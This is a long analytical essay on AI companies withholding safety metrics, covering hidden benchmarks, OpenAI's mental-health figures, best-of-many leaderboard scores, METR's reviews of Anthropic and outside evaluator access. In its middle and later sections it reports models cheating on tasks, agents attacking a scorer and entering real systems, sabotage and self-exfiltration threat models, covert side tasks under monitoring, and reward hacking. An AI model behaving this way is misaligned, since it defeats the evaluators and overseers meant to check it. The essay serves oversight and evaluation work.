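| The test items | Whether they include hints, long conversations and other hard cases |
| The scoring method | Whether a "good" response has to help the person or only has to refuse |
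| The raw results | Whether the grader made mistakes, and whether the company left out worse runs |
| The user data behind a rate | How often people in crisis write to the chatbot, and how many of them the company fails to detect |
| Results for unreleased models | Whether the company is already using a more dangerous model internally |

Hiding the test items does the least damage if everything else is public. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes close to this. MLCommons publishes its method, including the kinds of hazard it covers, but hides the official prompts. Outsiders can still argue about what should count as a hazard or an unsafe answer, but they have to trust that the hidden prompts are realistic.

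Withholding the scoring method is worse, because two chatbots could give identical replies to identical prompts and still score 95% and 70% if only the first company counts a bare refusal as a good response. If a company publishes the method but not the raw results, outsiders see only the failure rate. They can't read a hundred of the flagged responses and notice the grader's errors, which can make up most of the reported failures when real failures are rare.

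Researchers who can't get a company's user data have to ask people to donate their conversations. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has collected almost 450 accounts of people who became delusional while using chatbots. Other researchers analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people and found that user and chatbot both fed the delusion. Researchers can learn from such records how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often it happens, because people submit them when something has gone wrong and only the company can count all the other conversations.

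Results for unreleased models matter because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities soon after noticing them, so that everyone else has more time to prepare. A system card published on release day is too late to provide that extra time.

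### Which reasons for secrecy hold up

The best reason to keep a test secret is that it becomes less useful once it leaks. A developer that has the prompts can train on them, either deliberately or because they appear in text from the internet. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this can help, using data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar prompts, with limited benefits on other tasks.

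This justifies hiding test items, and any transcripts that contain them, only while the test is in use. It doesn't justify hiding how many items there are, how the company chose them or how large the margin of error is.

Developers may also be able to see unpublished prompts, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's API has to send the prompts to the developer. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that connect their models to Chatbot Arena through their own APIs can collect every prompt those models receive. Unless a contract or technical protection prevents this, companies could see the hidden tests used to evaluate their models.

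Publishing details can also help attackers. A transcript in which a model corrects someone's method for growing a virus is dangerous in itself and should be withheld, but a score is usually safe to publish. Anthropic could report that Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 hacking tasks without teaching anyone to hack. A high score for an unreleased model might encourage a hostile state to steal the model, which is a good reason to tell governments before the public but doesn't justify keeping the score from everyone.

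The privacy argument is strongest for conversations about mental health. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist". Her family and her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. NPR could read the nearly 1,800 pages only because her mother shared them. A company shouldn't publish such records, and deleting the names often wouldn't make them anonymous. But a monthly count of conversations about suicide doesn't identify anyone, so privacy doesn't explain why a company would withhold one.

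Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for withholding safety metrics to assess, because outsiders can't tell whether the hidden information is valuable or just embarrassing. A company has a fair case for withholding the design of its filters and results that would reveal a product before launch. It has a much weaker case for withholding its definition of an unsafe response, because readers need that definition to interpret a safety score. Tesla made this kind of trade-secret claim when it withheld robotaxi crash details that researchers needed for comparisons.

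A reader commenting on Transformer's article reasonably complains that people who call for transparency rarely explain how to get its benefits without leaking sensitive information to rivals or hostile states. Part of the answer is that the right level of secrecy depends on the risk. For biological weapons, there are good reasons to hide the prompts, the answers and some of the results. There are also good reasons to hide mental health conversations and, for a while, the test items, but few to hide the rates, definitions or error margins.

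### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures about its users' mental health that nobody else could have produced. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding the rates would count some people twice.

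NPR calculates that 0.15% of 900 million weekly users is 1.35 million people, though it applies the October rate to a later user count.

OpenAI also claimed that an update to GPT-5, its default model, had made poor responses 65% to 80% less common. This range comes from real conversations. The company ran automated tests as well, and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses. Converting the test scores into reductions in failures gives three sets of figures:

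| Type of conversation | Real conversations | Automated tests | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians saw much smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, whereas the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Rating errors probably also made the improvement look smaller, since the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses. If each clinician independently misjudged 15% of responses, two of them would agree about 74% of the time. A true fall in poor responses from 40% to 8%, an 80% reduction, would then look like a fall from 43% to 21%, a reduction of about half.

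The clinicians' results therefore don't refute the claim of 65% to 80%, but outsiders can't confirm it either. The claim depends on private conversations, the system that selects the relevant ones, and internal guides to good and bad responses that OpenAI describes only in outline.

OpenAI also published the 65% reduction in poor responses without the underlying rate, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still responds poorly. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.35 million people a week each had one conversation about suicide, and these rates applied to conversations, ChatGPT would still handle about 47,000 conversations a week badly in the first case and about 4,700 in the second.

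Even the reported share of users in distress depends on how the company measures it. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose 0.15% of users are suicidal, and the system catches 80% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.22% of users, nearly half of them wrongly. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the flagged share will drop to about 0.17%, a fall of more than a fifth, even though the users' condition hasn't changed. OpenAI gives no margins of error for its rates, though it warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

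OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides more test results, including some unflattering ones that OpenAI could have left out. The share of acceptable responses about extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the model's rate of made-up answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. The addendum also has two tests on self-harm, on which the model improved from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%. But the main post gives an improvement from 77% to 91% on a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, presumably a different test. Without the test items, readers can't tell which of the three best represents what people write to ChatGPT.

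### Steven Adler's objection

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, criticised these figures in the *New York Times* the same week. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's edited reprint of the essay, Adler objects that Altman gave little evidence, and that OpenAI's statistics on suicidal thoughts and psychosis lacked earlier figures to show whether things had improved. He wants OpenAI to report regularly, perhaps quarterly, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other safety data.

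Adler is right that a single month's figures can't show a trend in how many users are in distress. His objection is weaker for response quality, because OpenAI compared the new model with older ones. A trend in distress would be hard to interpret by itself. The share of suicidal users could rise because ChatGPT makes people's distress worse, or because more people who already feel suicidal turn to it for help.

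The website Deepfake Watch went further, calling such statistics little more than corporate theatre when they lack historical context. That is too harsh, because estimates of harm usually include no estimate of exposure, and even a rough one is much better than none.

If OpenAI had published its test and results, Adler could have rerun the test or shown that the prompts were too easy. Instead he had to argue about what the company owed the public. He based his case partly on OpenAI's record. For example, the company released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT without running a test for flattery that he says would have cost less than $10 in computing power. A company's record can reasonably guide how far people trust it, but it can't show whether the 65% figure is right. According to GMX, Adler has asked what ordinary people can do except take AI companies at their word.

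Private definitions also make it hard to compare companies. Anthropic reports that Claude responds appropriately to 98.6% of messages showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, while OpenAI reports 91% on its own test. These figures don't show that Claude is safer, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations and Anthropic's figure covers clear-cut ones. The two companies may also define a good response differently. Transluce could compare their models because it tested them all on the same kinds of simulated conversations and graded the responses in the same way.

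OpenAI partly answered the request for a trend in advance by warning that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. The warning is fair, but it isn't a good reason to publish nothing. A company that changes its method can measure one month both ways and publish both results so that readers can connect the old series to the new one.

### What OpenAI has published since

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI promised new tests that simulate long conversations but gave no new rates of distress or poor responses. In August 2026, NPR was still using the rate from October 2025.

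OpenAI then made its testing more open. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents an open benchmark built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 artificial conversations. Two specialists independently wrote grading criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. The criteria give each helpful or harmful behaviour between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

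Outsiders can now argue about the benchmark's items and criteria, which was impossible with the 2025 tests. Diario TI warns that the scores still aren't an independent clinical validation, because OpenAI built the benchmark, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results. The benchmark also can't replace the missing rates, because emergencies make up 28.3% of its conversations. That share is useful for testing but far higher than in ordinary use. Developers can also train on the conversations now that they are public.

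In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These figures come from a different kind of test than the 91% from 2025, so the three don't form a series.

Independent research suggests that chatbots have become safer. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Transluce found chatbots now almost never explicitly encourage suicide, whereas earlier models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated conversations. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London also found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. ChatGPT's responses have therefore probably improved a good deal,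 but only OpenAI can measure how often they still fail in real conversations.

### Publishing only the best score

A company can mislead people with accurate scores if it runs a test many times and publishes the best result. Suppose it tests ten variants of a model that all deserve a score of 90, and the test has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 93 on average. The best score will be below 90 only if all ten variants score below 90, which happens about once in a thousand times (0.5^10).

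The same thing can happen with failure rates. If ten variants each fail 2.8% of the time, and the company tests each on a fresh set of 1,000 cases, the lowest measured rate will be about 2.0% on average. That looks like a reduction of more than a quarter, although no variant is safer than the others. The effect is smaller if the company tests every variant on the same cases, because the measured rates then tend to be too high or too low together.

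Singh and colleagues showed that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. If Meta's 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would be about 2 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 1.54 for ten variants, so most of the advantage comes from the first few.

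To see how much chance alone could change a model's rank, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise. A company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

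Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect for variants that differ in quality, but they report an increase of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. These figures can't both be right for the same set-up, since testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. The result for identical copies is better evidence that the problem exists, though it doesn't show how much Meta gained from it.

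Part of any gain may also be real. If the variants differ, the one with the best score is probably better than average at pleasing Arena's users, and a company that releases it has chosen well. The public score misleads if readers take it as the result of one attempt, or if the company releases a different version. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the leaderboard version matched the public one. Most of them work at Cohere, a smaller competitor of the companies they criticise, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they disclose this and describe their own private submissions.

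"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time. A company could also choose its best variant with one test and publish that variant's score on a fresh test, where the luck that helped it win won't carry over. Neither remedy requires a company to reveal its prompts or its models' weights. Without these remedies, a reader who sees only the final score doesn't know whether it came from one attempt or was the best of thirty, and so can't tell how much to correct for selection.

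The choice of test items can also affect a comparison. OpenAI built its new tests of mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. An old model will look unusually weak on a test made from its own mistakes, and a new model that makes as many mistakes, but different ones, will seem to have improved. This may explain part of the 89% and 94% reductions in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests don't represent average use, but a reader could still accept the size of the improvement without allowing for the choice of cases.

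### What silence shows

People may assume that an unpublished result is bad. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this assumption can be rational. Suppose four companies know that their chatbots fail a crisis test 1%, 3%, 5% and 11% of the time. If none of them publishes, customers will expect each to have the average rate of 5%. The companies with rates of 1% and 3% will look better if they publish, so they do. Customers then expect the remaining two to average 8%, so the company with 5% publishes too. Customers can then infer that the company that hasn't published has the worst rate.

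The argument requires customers to know that each company has a result. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and that half of all companies never ran the test. Silence might then mean a bad score or no score. If *t* is the score at which a company gains nothing by publishing, it must equal the average score that customers expect from a silent company:

*t* = (0.25 + 0.25*t*²) / (0.5 + 0.5*t*)

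The numerator adds up the expected scores of the untested companies and of the tested ones that score below *t*, and the denominator is the share of companies in those two groups. The solution is about 0.41, so a tested company with a score of 0.4 can withhold it and be mistaken for one that never tested. Requiring companies to say which tests they have run, even without the results, would prevent this.

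A company may also withhold its score because publishing would harm it, whatever the score is. If every company has a score but publishing harms it as much as scoring a tenth of the scale lower would, all companies below 0.2 will stay silent. For AI companies, one such harm could be legal. By October 2026, families and others had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o, Digital Trends reports. A lawyer might well advise a company in that position not to publish even a fairly low failure rate, because it would confirm that the company knew about the failures.

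The theory further assumes that customers notice when a result is missing and agree on what a good result is. Few people check a chatbot's system card before using the chatbot. And on a test of hacking ability, a high score would appeal to a security firm that wants to buy the model but worry a regulator, so an unpublished score could mean that the model is either weak or dangerous.

Evaluators who grade companies on what they publish, as GuideLight did in August 2026, in effect turn this inference into a rule. This gives companies a reason to disclose more. But a company that tests carefully and publishes little could get a lower grade than one that publishes detailed evidence of a more dangerous model, so the grades measure openness better than they measure risk.

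Companies sometimes publish safety results only after releasing a model. According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and in the meantime nobody outside the company knew whether it had tested the model at all. The results, when they came out, were weak evidence of safety, but they showed no obvious danger. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

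OpenAI can't plausibly claim to have no figures on ChatGPT users in distress, because it calculated them in 2025. The lack of an update is only weak evidence that distress among users has grown, since it could have other causes, such as a change of method or the lawsuits, and a higher rate wouldn't necessarily reflect badly on the product. The lack of a newer failure rate for real conversations is somewhat more telling, because OpenAI has continued to publish simulated results that show improvement, and a similar improvement in real use would be even better news.

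## Independent checks on metrics the public cannot see

A company that keeps a safety metric secret can still let an outsider examine it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) found Anthropic's August 2026 report moderately reassuring, provided that the company hadn't silently left out the worst. People who read only the public version can't check that. An outsider with access to the company's files sometimes can, while other outsiders test released models without them. What these outsiders can establish depends on what they see, who chose them and who decides what they publish.

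### A review of a confidential report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes by itself. The company considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding a weakness in code to help a later model or copying itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests and lacked the ability to carry out an ambitious plan under the company's monitoring.

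METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses this argument. METR saw a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and the full report, including five passages that the public version leaves out. It also asked the company more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It rated each claim separately from the reasoning behind it. METR agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15 claims it rated, but found significant problems in the reasoning for 8. It was unsure about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

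METR had two main objections. The first was that Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognised them as tests, or whether recognising them changed its behaviour. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

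METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR would have been less confident without this evidence, which Anthropic didn't have when it released the model. The review therefore supports the claim that the risk was low more strongly than it supports the decision to release.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns but increased another. METR had been concerned that some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for such tasks had failed on 4% of the training tasks, but that people had checked these and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then treated the problem as minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task without attracting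 attention, and said that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

METR knew about the flaws in SHADE-Arena because Anthropic mentioned them. A reviewer who reads a report and asks questions can find a bad argument, but largely has to trust the company about the data. METR did have some data of its own, from measuring how long a task each model could complete. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

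Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. It kept its objections about evaluation awareness and the staff survey. METR (2026) published both versions of its review, so readers can see what changed. In May, METR wrote that it also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report on automated research after a similar review. These revisions improved Anthropic's arguments, but Opus 4.6 was already in public use.

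METR's recommendations could do more to reduce risk. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and METR wanted it to monitor close to 100%. If Anthropic chose sessions at random and its monitor recognised every harmful action in them, the company would miss a single harmful action 90% of the time, but would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty in separate sessions (1 − 0.9^20). Wider monitoring therefore helps most with rare actions, which tests before release are also likely to miss. METR also wanted Anthropic to set aside some alignment tests that nobody uses to improve the model, so that good results on them would be stronger evidence that the model is aligned.

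### Redactions and vetoes

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said it removed text from the public version because the text might directly increase the risk of misuse, or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. For an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had shown METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

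METR made the same kind of check for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought the company could have published part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions, so a reader could follow most of the argument without it.

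The redactions in METR's November 2026 assessment of research acceleration were much more serious, because they covered most of the best evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't redo the estimate.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, he argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The argument is plausible, but both the safety and commercial reasons are grounds for hiding the same evidence, so an outsider can't tell whether the safety reason alone would have been enough.

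Reviewers can say whether confidential evidence matters to their conclusions even when they cannot publish it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Such a statement lets readers see how much they have to take on trust without revealing the confidential information.

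A veto is worse than a redaction because it can hide the reviewer's conclusion as well as the evidence. Anthropic could have blocked METR's Opus 4.6 review but allowed its publication. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. Anthropic could also have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review based only on the internal version of the August report. It didn't redact that review either, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

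Even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so if the review had never appeared, people would have had good reason to suspect that Anthropic had blocked it. If a review is secret, a company can veto it without readers knowing that it existed.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had embedded six METR employees in the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents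 or practices.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, which differ from its earlier arrangements with METR mainly in who controls publication:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Opus 4.6 review | The full report, an internal critique and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR's acceleration assessment | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say that it had |
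| First tier, including SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve publication |
| Second tier | More information | Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly object |
| Third tier, METR's embedded staff | Nearly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Similar to the second tier |

Embedded evaluators can look for problems that a company's report doesn't mention. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. An evaluator who hears about a failed experiment from an employee can ask to see the results. METR also wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, who may speak more freely without a manager present.

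SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which disclosed a serious lapse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, but the filters didn't run on contractors' chats until April 2026. They could have scored very well on a benchmark throughout those eleven months, because it would have tested how well they worked when they were on. Checking whether they were on requires access to the company's systems or an honest report from the company. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

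Anthropic also plans to work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Clubic reports that Anthropic requires independent evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Faculty's tests may be very good, but it is hard to call a partner on that scale financially independent.

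OpenAI has also promised to embed evaluators, but it had not presented a plan when Tom's Hardware published its article in October. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. NDTV adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine a model's training as well as the finished model. It proposes "training-run assessments", in which evaluators study earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Third parties would do these assessments themselves or verify the developer's safety claims. Apollo argues that testing only the final version will not be enough to detect scheming.

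The proposal would help with a weakness of ordinary testing. Suppose an early version of a model sabotages 5% of test tasks and the final version sabotages none. The developer may have removed the tendency, or it may have trained the model on similar tests until the model learned to recognise them. The final score is zero either way, but the training records could show whether the improvement coincided with training on such tests. Checking those records would require access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo would like to do such assessments, so it has an interest in developers accepting the idea.

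### What outside access has found so far

Neither of METR's recent reviews of the August Risk Report came from the embedded arrangement. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared five days after Anthropic's announcement, but they had agreed to it under older terms. McCandlish says the acceleration assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that, for the assessment, METR analysed data that Anthropic had provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. This greater access let METR make its own estimate, whereas in the Opus 4.6 review it mostly judged Anthropic's.

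METR has also tested companies' safeguards from the inside. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), one of its employees spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These findings are easier to verify than a judgement about overall risk, because the tester can demonstrate each vulnerability to the company. The company can then fix it, even if the public never learns the details.

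Investigations of incidents have made less progress. METR published a brief investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in August 2026, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no report on the four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems. The Indian Express notes that the acceleration assessment is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

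Answering some questions about Anthropic's incidents requires an outsider who can choose what to search. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In a published follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models, dates and kinds of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents. Anthropic has since described a fourth. Outsiders can learn little about how complete the review was from the large number of runs if they don't know which runs the company left out.

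### Public tests by outsiders

Independent testers can measure how a released model behaves without access to the developer's offices. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has launched a public tracker that compares leading models on 17 benchmarks, covering topics including reward hacking, attacks with hidden instructions, manipulative design, and political or other bias. According to iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

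The differences between models were large. On reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. On resistance to hidden instructions, Google's Gemini 4 models did best:

| Model | Reward hacking | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | – |
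| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% |

A dash means the press accounts give no figure. The figure for Kimi comes from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which also notes that a model's performance can vary greatly with the type of test.

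The small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a difference between models. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could explain most of the difference between Astra and the two Claude models, though it couldn't explain the difference between the Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The attack success rates depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt on Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attempts would rise to about 14% within 100. Real attackers may do better by learning from each failure, or worse if they keep trying variations of an attack that doesn't work. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

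Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter wants the tracker to help companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. These companies don't get the filters a developer puts around its own product, so a test of how the model behaves by default is close to what they need. The results are less informative about a chatbot with several layers of protection.

Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models in the comparison and could have steered the tests towards their strengths. The results show no obvious sign of favouritism, since Nvidia's Nemotron came last on hidden instructions and its open models were among the worst for reward hacking.

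An outside tester who tests every model the same way prevents developers from grading themselves and publishing only their best attempt. But models can still recognise the scenarios as tests, developers can still train on them, and the tracker can't measure how often a deployed agent gets a chance to cheat or how much damage the cheating does.

Passing a test can also mean little. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that tests how well safeguards withstand attacks, describes the nonprofit's standard as deliberately modest. A model that meets it has withstood only attack techniques that anyone can look up.

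### What laws require

Developers can end most of these arrangements by withdrawing their consent. The law still requires them to test and disclose some things, but it leaves much of the method up to them.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to regulators. The Act doesn't require developers to publish their scores. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

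The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. They propose a common way to describe types and levels of access. This would help the public too, because "an outside group tested the model" can mean that the group spent an afternoon using a chatbot or months working with internal data.

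California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state. They can redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit.

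Other California proposals concern the auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditor misconduct. The first version of SB 813 had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and gave certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

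Six companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty.

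### Whether an audit checks risk or compliance

SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking its own published safety plan. An auditor can check compliance fairly objectively. If a plan requires filters to run on every conversation, the auditor can look for conversations where they didn't run. But a developer can write a plan with weak requirements, and an auditor who checks only compliance could then approve a dangerous model.

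A model can also cross a safety threshold while posing little risk. METR, for example, thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for research acceleration but posed a low catastrophic risk. An auditor who checked only the threshold or only the catastrophic risk would have reported just one of these findings. Anthropic needed both, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

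The eleven months without filters also raise questions about both compliance and risk. A compliance auditor would ask when the filters were off and for whom. A risk assessor would ask whether any of the 133 million chats contained dangerous help, and whether the contractors could have used it. The lack of filters could have done no harm, or most of the risk could come from a single conversation.

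Reviewing a developer's claims is a compromise between these approaches. The reviewer can disagree with a conclusion about risk, as METR did with parts of the Opus 4.6 argument, but the company decides which risks to discuss. METR's Frontier Risk Report avoids this limit because METR chose the risk to study: AI agents operating inside a company but outside the company's control. METR examined four companies for the report, though it still needed their cooperation.

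### Dependence, expertise and leaks

Critics worry that evaluators will go easy on companies that choose them. Tom's Hardware reports comparisons with conflicts of interest in accounting, where companies pay their own auditors. Some critics want governments to regulate AI companies instead of leaving oversight to private auditors. METR avoids part of this problem by not accepting payment for its risk assessments, and donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months before August 2026. But companies give it access to models and computing credits, which METR acknowledges using for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A company could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing them.

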